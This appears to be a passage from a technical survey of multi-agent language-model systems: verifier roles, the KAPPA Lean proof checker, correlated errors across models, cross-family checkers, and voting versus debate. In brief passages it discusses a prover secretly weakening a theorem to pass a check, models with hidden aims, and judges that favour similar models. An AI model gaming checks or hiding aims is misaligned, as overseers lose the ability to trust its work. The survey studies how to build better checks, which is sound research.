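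Gemini 3 Flash was also the worst of the three verifiers, so the result may not hold for other models. On a set of 90 tasks, most of them also among the 155, removing the verifier raised Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate from 25.6% to 27.8% but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 37.8% to 33.3%. Some results on that set are hard to explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, passed 7.8% of the tasks with the full requirements and 27.8% without them, so the test's format may have affected some scores as much as the roles did.

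Whether the whole team beat a single agent depended on the task. Kim and colleagues sorted the 155 tasks into five groups by the single agent's score. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent in the lowest-scoring group and 8.8 points higher in the next, but 6.8 to 10.1 points lower in the other three. On average, the team scored 0.5 points higher.

One hard task involved a build in three programming languages with conflicting file layouts, and only the requirements specified which layout was correct. The single agent spent most of its turns on the wrong part and scored 0.45. In the team, the planner identified the right layout, the verifier rejected two faulty attempts, and the final version passed every check. On an easy task, a planner has less to add, and a verifier can interfere and spoil work that was already right.

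The contrast between hard and easy tasks is probably exaggerated. If the single agent happened to have a bad run on a task, that task lands in the "hard" group, and any second attempt would tend to do better, with or without a team. The reverse happens in the "easy" group. Sorting the tasks by a separate set of single-agent runs would remove this effect.

TeamBench also shows how information is lost when the role that does the work can't see the requirements. The planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% of those terms appeared in what the executors then typed or read. An executor can follow a requirement without repeating its words, so the true loss is smaller, but some requirements never reached the code. Kim and colleagues introduced this restriction to make the roles depend on each other, and most builders have little reason to copy it.

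Enforced permissions are still worth having because a verifier that cannot change the work can only judge what another role produced. The system's builder can then compare its verdicts with the truth and discover that half of the failing submissions get through. When only prompts set the roles, a good final result could mean that the verifier judged well or that it did the executor's job.

### KAPPA: separate roles around a proof assistant

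*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes a working system in which most of these choices are deliberate. The system checks the proofs in statistics papers by translating them into Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a program can check every step. That program, Lean's kernel, is small and is not a language model. Claude models fill the other roles, each with its own context and only the rules it needs.

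| Role | Model | What it works from | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Sonnet | The printed result and its proof | The statement in Lean, with one open item for each step of the proof |
| Gate | Opus | The draft and the paper | Approval, or a rejection with reasons |
| Prover | Sonnet, then Opus if it gets stuck | The approved statement and the paper's proof | The Lean proof |
| Issue checker | Opus | A step that the prover could not justify | A ruling, with a counterexample if possible |
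| Auditor | Opus | The finished files and the gate's record | The final audit, or a review of the issue checker's ruling |
| Fact-checker | Opus | The draft report and the project's records | A list of claims that the records don't support |

Two smaller roles list the paper's results and gather material for the report, and a coordinator assigns the work. Whenever a role tries to write a file or run a command, a script checks whether that role is allowed to. The coordinator can't write proofs or reviews, and reviewers can't change what they review.

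One test paper includes the claim that *x*² ≥ *x* for every real number *x*. The prover could not justify the proof's argument and stopped. The issue checker then wrote a counterexample in Lean, *x* = 1/2, and the kernel accepted it. The system recorded an error only after a further call confirmed that the refuted statement was the one printed in the paper and not a stronger one.

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the Lean statement from the listed assumptions, but not that the Lean statement matches the paper's theorem. Suppose the theorem states that a single constant *C* works for every sample size *n*. If the drafter lets *C* depend on *n*, the result is easy to prove, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The planner's own tests in the billing task had the same weakness.

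KAPPA has the gate compare the statement with the paper before the prover starts work. The system then stores a fingerprint of the approved statement, a short code that changes if the statement does, and the auditor checks the finished version against it. This prevents the prover from secretly weakening the theorem to make it easier to prove. In one published paper, the gate rejected a draft in which a false assumption would have made the theorem vacuously true.

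She and Wang tested KAPPA on three published papers, using the versions from before their authors publicly corrected them. KAPPA found the published error in each paper. They also gave the papers directly to Claude Opus 5.5, once as a single agent with Lean and once as a chat without tools, and it found the same errors both times. KAPPA classified all 23 results correctly, while the single agent classified 20 correctly and the chat 21.

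The two systems differed more clearly in the evidence behind their verdicts. For six results, the single agent relied on an unstated assumption, proved a narrower statement than the paper's, or gave no Lean evidence. For instance, it reported one theorem as proved when its files covered only one of the theorem's two cases. None of KAPPA's verdicts had any of these faults.

The comparison has limits. The system's developers ran it, Claude agents did the first grading under written rules, and KAPPA used more calls. KAPPA's first checks of the three papers cost $36 to $65 each. She and Wang consider their whole test of 42 results in seven papers too small to estimate error rates.

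The fact-checker's results provide some evidence for separating writers from reviewers. The coordinator wrote the first draft of every report, and the fact-checker compared each draft with the stored records. It found 9 to 25 problems per draft, including a suggested correction that no review had proposed. There is no count of the problems it missed.

Permissions also caused a failure. In an earlier version, the gate judged a simple statement to be faithful, but the permission system refused its command to compile the file because of how the gate had written the command. Without the compilation result, the gate failed the statement twice, and work on a result that depended on the statement never began. The next version accepts every form of the permitted commands and stops with an explanation if it refuses one that should have run. She and Wang describe the permissions as protection against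 agents' mistakes, not as a security barrier.

A misreading shared by the drafter and the gate is harder to guard against. Both are Claude models, and if they misread a sentence in the paper the same way, the fingerprint will preserve the mistake and the kernel will certify a proof of the misread statement. KAPPA's report therefore shows the Lean version of each main result and gives the original's location in the paper, so that a reader can compare the two.

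## Giving the checking role to a different model

If KAPPA's drafter and gate misread a sentence in the same way, one remedy is to run the gate on another developer's model. This helps if the second model makes different mistakes and can recognise the first model's mistakes.

### What new weights change

A model's weights depend on the text its developer collected, the answers the developer rewarded, and the random numbers from which training started. A second developer makes these choices separately, so a misconception in one model may be missing from the other. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from Jin and colleagues, who found that each of their six models was more lenient towards its own errors than towards the other models' errors. A second model is also less likely to have acquired the same hidden aim in training, which matters most for a monitor.

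Even separate developers train on much of the same public text, including its common mistakes, and use similar methods to turn a program that continues text into an assistant. Some also train on text that another developer's model wrote, a practice called distillation. The developer's name can then be misleading. For example, the four "DeepSeek" models in the comparison by Lu and colleagues are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. A builder who used one of them to check a Qwen model would be pairing two models with related weights.

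### How often two models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. (This is a different Kim from the one who audited TeamBench.) Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford collection of test results, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, against 12.7% by chance.

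Random choice is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one option attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two models with nothing else in common will agree about 54% of the time when both are wrong. This weakens the inference that the models are similar internally, but it doesn't make the second model a better checker, because it will still miss the mistakes it shares with the first, whatever their cause.

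Kim and colleagues then looked at which pairs matched most often. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company matched on 6.6 percentage points more of the questions they both got wrong, and two with the same architecture on 7.6 points more. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, but accuracy mattered much more. According to their regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Accurate models may match more because the questions they still get wrong have a tempting wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, since two good models would both give the true answer and be marked wrong.

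A builder can infer little from two models' names about whether they will make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

The figure is higher still on a legal test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors may not fully explain the vote's low score, because it counted weak and strong models equally.

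### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors should make a judge too generous to models that resemble it. To test this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, first needed a better measure of resemblance than kappa, which counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their measure, CAPA, keeps kappa's correction for chance but changes what counts as agreeing. For each question, it uses the probability that the two models would pick the same option:

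observed agreement = average over questions of the sum, over options *o*, of *p*₁(*o*) · *p*₂(*o*)

Here *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the probabilities the two models give to option *o*. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and every question has *k* options, then

expected agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1)

Pair A from the earlier kappa example shows the difference. Both judges were right on 70 of 100 items and both wrong on 20, which gave a kappa of 0.73. Suppose these were four-option questions and each judge put all its probability on one answer. If the judges gave the same wrong answer on all 20, CAPA is 0.76. If they gave different wrong answers on ten of them, CAPA falls to 0.52 but kappa stays at 0.73.

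Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B got only 41% of the multiple-choice questions right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%.

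A comparison can therefore be unfair even when it excludes the judge's own answers. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted any wrong answer that matched its own. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

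Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Harder questions explained little of this trend. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that similar training methods contribute. An unusual architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid it. The study shows only a correlation, because nobody has a way to make a model less similar to another without also changing how capable it is. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so the study does not show whether the trend has continued.

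Both studies measure what happens when models answer the same question, which is not how most checkers work.

### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues had models check finished solutions, using 37 open models and nine sets of questions, which included mathematics, logic puzzles, general knowledge and science. They measured the improvement from the reject-and-resample procedure described earlier:

verifier gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right)

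In the earlier example, where accuracy rose from 60% to 69%, the gain is 9 points.

The formula assumes that the program can draw as many answers as it needs. Lu and colleagues tested it on 144 pairs of models, allowing at most ten attempts per question, and found that it predicted the real improvement well, and better with ten attempts than with three. But a checker that rejects nearly everything can also have a large gain. Suppose the maker is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 5% of right answers and 0.5% of wrong ones. The gain is about 34 percentage points, but the program needs an average of 31 attempts for each accepted answer.

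The main comparison used 21 models that their developers had trained further after the initial stage of predicting text. Each model checked its own answers, answers from its own family, and answers from other families. Average gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families. Lu and colleagues plot these averages but don't give the numbers, so their paper supports this order but not precise sizes.

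Part of this order may arise because the averages include different makers. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from checking its own work. When it checks other families, some of the makers are much weaker, and one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60 points. A strong model would therefore look more useful when checking other families than when checking itself, even if it had no bias towards its own reasoning.

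A second analysis tests for that bias more directly. Lu and colleagues used 12 models and measured how similar the maker's and checker's solutions were in wording and content. In the 108 pairs from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers from makers whose solutions resembled their own, and their gains were smaller. The result was in the same direction when they measured similarity as the probability the checker assigned to the maker's text, minus the average that all checkers assigned to it. Subtracting the average in effect compares several checkers on the same maker's answers, so the result cannot easily be explained by some makers' errors being harder to spot. It could still be explained by differences in how lenient the checkers are in general.

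Further training for reasoning raised the problem-solving accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by an average of 8.2% and that of Qwen3 models by 35.4%. When the trained models checked their own work, they accepted more wrong answers and gained less than the untrained models did, but they gained more when they checked the work of other model families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already checked their work by the time they answer. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If this explanation is right, a small gain from self-checking is not a fault in the model, because the first answer already includes much of the benefit. Adding another self-check is still of little use to a builder.

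The gains also depended on the task, as in the earlier Sudoku and trivia tests. They were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for science, social science and general knowledge, even when the checker came from another model family.

### A fact-checking auditor from another family

In their main run, Pavlíček and colleagues changed which models acted as advocate, challenger and auditor, while every model read the same prepared evidence on 300 claims. They used two Qwen models (9 and 27 billion weights), Google's Gemma (31 billion) and Nvidia's Nemotron (30 billion). The auditor could not see whether a quotation had been offered for or against the claim.

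Each model also judged the claims on its own, in a single call. The 9B Qwen model was right on 186 claims, the 27B Qwen on 156, Gemma on 157 and Nemotron on 99. The table shows how much their errors overlapped.

| Pair of single judges | Kappa | Same wrong verdict when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B and Gemma | 0.78 | 115 of 124 |
| Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B | 0.52 | 65 of 88 |
| Qwen 27B and Nemotron | 0.52 | 109 of 132 |
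| Qwen 9B and Gemma | 0.51 | 62 of 88 |
| Gemma and Nemotron | 0.51 | 104 of 132 |
| Qwen 9B and Nemotron | 0.28 | 57 of 94 |

The two models with the most similar errors came from different developers, and the two sizes of Qwen overlapped much less.

Much of this overlap seems to come from caution. The 27B Qwen judge answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, and the 9B judge did so on 93. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence gave the crime and the sentence but not the men's names. Human fact-checkers labelled the claim "supported", and so did the 9B judge, but the 27B judge and Gemma both found the evidence insufficient because the names were missing. Their shared answer came from a strict reading of an instruction that asked for evidence of the whole claim, not from a false belief about the case.

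The next table shows the results when the researchers changed the auditor. They compared the procedure with a single judge running on the same model as the advocate and challenger. "Gain" is the rise in accuracy when the procedure's verdict replaced the judge's. Whenever the procedure abstained, they kept the judge's verdict.

| Advocate and challenger | Auditor | Kappa with the advocate's model as single judge | Kappa with the auditor's model as single judge | Verdicts that were right | Gain |
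|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 78% | 3.0 points |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 0.56 | 0.53 | 79% | 3.7 points |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 79% | 6.7 points |
| Qwen 27B | Gemma | 0.54 | 0.65 | 77% | 7.0 points |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 0.34 | 0.62 | 81% | 10.0 points |

Changing the auditor from Qwen 27B to Gemma did not make the verdicts more independent of the single Qwen judge. Agreement with that judge, measured by kappa, was 0.54 with the Gemma auditor and 0.43 with the Qwen auditor. The 95% intervals (0.40 to 0.67 and 0.28 to 0.58) overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. On claims the Qwen judge got wrong, 32 of the 59 verdicts with the Gemma auditor were also wrong, compared with 24 of 52 with the Qwen auditor.

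The verdicts depended mostly on which model was the auditor. Two versions of the procedure with the same auditor agreed on 85% to 95% of the claims, even when different models had quoted the evidence. Versions with the same advocate and challenger but a different size of Qwen as auditor agreed on 72% to 75%. The auditor decides which quotations count, so the procedure works much like a second judge that reads one quotation at a time.

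The largest gain, 10 points, came from pairing the cautious 27B model with the more decisive 9B auditor from its own family. With that auditor, the 27B judge got 186 verdicts right, the same number the 9B model got right alone in a single call. Pavlíček and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions while working with the 9B model and ran every model with reasoning switched off, so the larger models might have done better under other conditions.

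The early run on 100 claims, in which the 9B model filled every role, shows how much kappa can depend on the task. Of the procedure's 50 verdicts, 25 were right and matched a right single judgment, 3 were right where the single judgment was wrong, and 22 were wrong along with it. Pavlíček and colleagues did not give a kappa for this run, but simple arithmetic on the counts supplies one. The procedure was right on 56% of the 50 claims and the single judge on 50%:

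expected agreement = 0.56 × 0.50 + 0.44 × 0.50 = 0.50

kappa = (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88

The same model in the same roles had a kappa of 0.65 in the main run, which used different claims, better evidence and no searching. The drop from 0.65 is larger than any change the Gemma auditor produced, although 50 claims are too few for a precise comparison.

### How both studies can be right

Lu and colleagues found that a checker from another family usually helps more, while Pavlíček and colleagues found no added benefit. The tasks explain part of the difference. In mathematics and logic, an error often leaves a step that does not follow, and a second model can find it by working through the solution. In the fact-checking task, many errors came from misjudging how much evidence is enough. Two models with the same standard of proof will make the same errors of this kind, even if they learned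 from entirely different text. Lu and colleagues also found smaller gains on tasks that depend on knowledge.

The strength of the checkers also differed. Lu's models ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters, so the cross-family averages include cases where a strong model checked a weak one. Gemma and the 27B Qwen model, by contrast, were almost equally accurate on the claims, so replacing one with the other changed the model family without adding ability.

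The two studies also measured different things, and a checker can share many errors with the maker and still be useful. Suppose the maker answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the checker would answer 80 correctly, with all 20 of its mistakes repeating the maker's. Kappa is 0.55, about the same as with the Gemma auditor. But if the checker accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 60% across all answers to 75% among those accepted. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Gemma auditor also barely increased the gain in accuracy, 7.0 points against 6.7.

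What the checker reads may also matter. Lu's checkers read the maker's full solution and were more likely to accept it if it resembled what they would have written. The fact-checking auditor could not see what the advocate or challenger had concluded, so it saw less reasoning that might resemble its own. Hiding the conclusions may already have removed some of the bias that using a checker from a different model family would remove. Neither study tested this. A direct test would compare checkers from the maker's family with checkers from another family, each with and without the maker's reasoning.

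In the radiology experiment described earlier, replacing the identical checker with another company's model also made no difference distinguishable from chance.

### A different model also has to be good enough

Choosing the checker that overlaps least with the judge can select a poor model, because a poor model easily makes different errors. Nemotron had the lowest kappa with the 9B Qwen judge, 0.28, but it was also the worst checker available. It was right on 15 of the claims that the Qwen judge got wrong, but wrong on 102 that the Qwen judge got right.

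Other studies also support the need for a competent checker. In Jain's experiment on competition mathematics, a stronger model from another family was 3.5 points better at choosing among the solutions than the model that wrote them, and a weaker one was 2.3 points worse. *Variation in Verification* tested 15 models both as writers of solutions and as checkers. According to Pavlíček and colleagues' summary, it shows that a checker's accuracy rises with its own ability to solve the problem.

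*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) shows the same pattern with a check that needs less computation. The check treats a second model's uncertainty about the first model's answer as a sign that the answer may be wrong. The small model OLMo-7B was right 39% of the time. The uncertainty of three more accurate models separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 for OLMo's own uncertainty. For Qwen-7B, which was right 59% of the time, using a second model made the check worse. Two slightly more accurate models scored 0.63 and 0.67, while Qwen's own uncertainty scored 0.82.

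When a review lists faults, a second model is useful if it finds faults the first one misses. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the material from *Cross-Context Review*, which contains 150 planted errors, and compared Claude's fresh-context reviews with reviews by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A single review by GPT-5.4 did not score significantly differently from one by Claude, and one by Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better. But reviews by two different models overlapped less than two reviews by Claude. Two Claude reviews shared 52% of the errors that either found, compared with 37% to 46% for two different models. One Claude review and one review by another model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews.

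The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its apparent advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The earlier cautions about planted errors and the records of the Claude reviews apply here too.

### Choosing a checker by measurement

A builder can compare candidate checkers with an on-policy test like the one described earlier, counting each checker's false accepts and false rejects on new outputs from the maker. The candidates should include the maker in a fresh context, because the builder already has that option.

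The table shows invented results for 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong.

| Checker | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | All rejections | Accepted outputs that are right | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's model, fresh context | 120 | 32 | 112 | 86.5% | 6.5 points |
| Equally able model, other developer | 90 | 48 | 158 | 89.3% | 9.3 points |
| Small model, other developer | 60 | 280 | 420 | 89.7% | 9.7 points |

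The small model disagrees with the maker most often and has the largest gain, but two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes. Compared with the equally able model, it stops 30 more wrong outputs but also rejects 232 more right ones. It is the better choice only if one undetected error does more harm than about eight mistaken rejections. By the same calculation, the equally able model is a better checker than the maker's own model if an undetected error does more than about half as much harm as a mistaken rejection, as it does in most systems that need a checker.

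The builder should therefore discard candidates that reject too many right outputs, then choose the one that accepts the fewest of the maker's wrong outputs. If two are close, the builder should prefer the one whose separate answers differ more from the maker's, because a program can detect those differences. The developer's name is useful for deciding which models to test, but the final choice should depend on the test results. Kim and colleagues similarly advise calibrating each pair of judge and model against known answers.

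A different checker need not be slower. The fact-checking procedure took 299 seconds per claim with Qwen 27B in every role and 169 seconds with Gemma as the auditor, with nearly the same number of tokens. Most of the effort goes into labelling outputs to measure how often the checker misses errors. If the maker errs 20% of the time, the builder needs about 1,000 labelled outputs to get 200 wrong ones. Labelling them takes a person 83 hours at five minutes each, and the measured miss rate is still uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way.

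The builder has to repeat the test when either developer updates its model. Using a second developer's model may also mean sending that developer confidential data. Each candidate needs instructions that suit it, written using examples that are not in the test. Otherwise the comparison may favour whichever model the builder has worked with longest. A builder without the labels for this test can choose a model from another developer that is at least as accurate as the maker on similar tasks. That is a reasonable guess, but it does not justify multiplying the two models' miss rates as though their errors were independent.

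## Comparing extra roles with extra samples at equal cost

Every checker adds calls, and a builder could use those calls for more samples from the maker instead. Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer often raises accuracy without any critic or evaluator. A test that compares a four-role system with a single call therefore mixes the effect of the roles with the effect of extra computation. An equal-budget comparison separates these effects by giving both systems the same number of calls or tokens.

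### Five votes on two bills

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the program sends the model the same question in several fresh contexts, extracts the final answer from each reply and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the program asks the billing model for two amounts. For a customer who joins on 16 April, each call has a 20% chance of a slip, such as losing a day. For a customer who subscribes for all of January, nine calls in ten assume a thirty-day month and answer 31 euros. A vote of five is right if at least three calls are right. For the April bill, the chance of that is

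10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

| | One call right | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 15 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| April bill (random slips) | 80% | 94.2% | 99.6% |
| January bill (shared misconception) | 10% | 0.9% | close to 0% |

Voting lowers accuracy on the January bill because it discards the one answer in ten that was right. The calls are independent draws in both rows, but they all use the same weights, which make 31 euros the most likely answer for the January bill. If 90 of 100 questions are like the April bill and ten are like the January bill, one call gets 73% right and a vote of five gets 85%. Adding more votes cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

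### Debate among copies

In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues proposed letting the copies read each other's answers, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. The procedure has no opposing rewards, unlike the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed for oversight:

1. Each copy answers the question alone.
2. The program shows each copy the other copies' replies and asks it to keep or revise its answer.
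3. After a set number of rounds, the program takes a majority vote over the final answers.

According to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), Du and colleagues reported gains from debate over a single call on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. But three copies debating for three rounds write nine replies, so some of the gain could have come from the extra answers and the vote.

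Later comparisons supported that suspicion. In the research that Pavlíček and colleagues review, debate did not reliably beat voting and was more sensitive to its settings. A single agent with a strong prompt performed almost as well as the best discussion method, and copies of a model sometimes switched from a right answer to the group's wrong one. Huang and colleagues found that debate did no better than voting when both used the same number of replies.

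Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested voting separately from discussion. They ran five copies of a small model on seven tests, with three kinds of debate: each copy read all the others, read only some of them, or worked through a central copy. The table gives average accuracy, and the debate figure for each model is the best of nine settings.

| Model | One call | Best debate | Vote of five, no debate |
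|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote won with five replies, while the best debate settings needed 15 because every copy answered again in each of two rounds.

For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from one arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and the best overall debate setting scored 76%. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, voting still led by about two points with the arithmetic test excluded. It is safer to conclude that discussion added little to the vote than that it generally does harm.

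### Why discussion may not raise expected accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how copies change their answers. Each copy assigns points to every possible answer and picks its reply at random, with probabilities proportional to those points. After reading the replies, it adds one point to each answer for every copy that gave that answer.

Suppose the right answer has 6 of a copy's 10 points, so the copy gives it 60% of the time. Five such copies reply, and each copy counts all five replies, including its own. On average three of them are right, and the copy's share for the right answer becomes

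(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.60

If all five replies are right, the share rises to 11/15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 47%. These changes cancel on average. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Choi and colleagues prove that a copy's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever the average belief in that answer among the copies it reads equals its own.

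The model also suggests why voting after the debate can help less than voting before it. The copies have all read the same replies, so their answers become more alike, and the vote has fewer random errors to cancel out.

However, the copies in this model only count answers. If a sound argument persuades more copies than a faulty one, the average belief in the right answer will rise. The proof leaves out this possible advantage of debate, so experiments are needed to test whether its result holds in practice. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of the individual copies stayed nearly flat over the rounds, which fits the model.

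They also tried biasing the debate toward correct answers. Debate improved greatly when a program locked in every right answer as soon as it appeared, but this requires the answer key. In a version that doesn't need the key, copies that agreed with the majority kept their answers. This raised Qwen's two-round average from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

### Equal caps on reasoning tokens

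Systems that produce the same number of replies can differ in how much they reason, so some studies limit the tokens a system may use for reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave the whole allowance to a single call or divided it among several. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Their multi-call designs included a planner that split the question into steps for successive workers, two debaters, and a group of two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. The table shows accuracy averaged over models and question sets.

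| Cap on reasoning tokens | Single call | Planner and workers | Debate | Solvers, extractor and sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the first row because 100 tokens were too few for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens and above, the single call either performed best or was statistically indistinguishable from the best system.

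The strongest results for debate came from Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, the harder set of questions. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single call 41.9%. But methods with the same cap can use different numbers of tokens. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000, the single call produced about 260 tokens of visible reasoning and the planner's team about 530. Gemini's single calls may have stopped reasoning too early. When Tran and Kiela asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work through the question's ambiguities before answering, the single call scored 45.5%, which closed most of the gap.

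Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument for the single call. Messages between agents are made from the context that a single agent already has, so they cannot contain more information about the answer. An ideal reader of the whole context would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, so the argument can't settle which procedure works better in practice. For example, voting over five sampled answers raises accuracy, even though the samples contain no information about the right answer beyond what the model and question already supply.

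It does suggest that a team might help when a model uses its context badly. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the text that Qwen3-30B read. The single call did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the planner's team did better when they replaced 70%. The single call stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic.

Other 2026 results are mixed, and the margins are small. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a workshop study in which debate beat voting by 1.3 points at equal running time, which is within the margin of uncertainty. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports debate slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with copies that revised their own answers without seeing the other copies' answers. On a set of difficult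 academic questions, revising alone was as good as debate or better for all three models.

### What the copies read also costs money

Ferreira and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons, with 23 small open models and 100 problems per task. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine separate answers.

| Task | One call | Debate | Vote of nine | Debate with personas |
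|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
| Everyday knowledge | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% | 81.9% |

The only statistically significant difference was on everyday knowledge, where voting did better. In a separate test of debate with teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after team members read each other's responses once, then stayed roughly level through five rounds.

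The two methods generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because each copy read the others' replies. Suppose a question takes 100 tokens and each reply 500. Nine separate calls read 900 tokens and write 4,500, for a total of 5,400. In a three-round debate, each of three copies also reads three replies before each of the last two rounds, which adds 3 · 3 · 500 · 2 = 9,000 tokens and brings the total to 14,400. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) criticises earlier budget studies for not counting this reading.

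Long transcripts can also distort the comparison. In some of Ferreira and colleagues' early runs, the debate exceeded the server's context limit without any warning. Fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to level with it. A builder whose multi-role system does badly should first check that every call received its full text.

### Telling copies to be different experts

A persona is an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a doctor or an economist. Builders hope that different personas will make different mistakes. Solo Performance Prompting, which Zhenhailong Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, has one model choose personas suited to the task and play all of them. According to the summary in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026), with several detailed personas the model solved problems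 better and invented fewer facts than with a single persona or a fixed number of them. The benefit appeared in GPT-4 but not in less capable models.

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from variety among personas. They wrote 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans, and measured how differently each model represented them internally. For each model, they then built 11 teams of three personas, ranging from nearly identical to the most different.

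Teams with nearly identical personas scored lower than debate without personas, by 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on academic questions and 7.3 on everyday knowledge. Teams with more varied personas did the same as those teams or slightly better, so having a persona at all seems to have caused the loss. More varied personas did not make the copies' first answers disagree more often.

Zen master personas are a harsh test of the idea, however, and Choi and colleagues got more encouraging results with ordinary professions. On a medical exam, they gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B roles such as doctor and psychologist. The personas hardly changed the average accuracy of a single reply (78.7% without them, 78.9% with them), but they raised the accuracy of the vote from 79.4% to 82.4%. On school mathematics, personas lowered the average accuracy of a single reply from 87.1% to 80.5%, but the vote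 stayed at about 94%.

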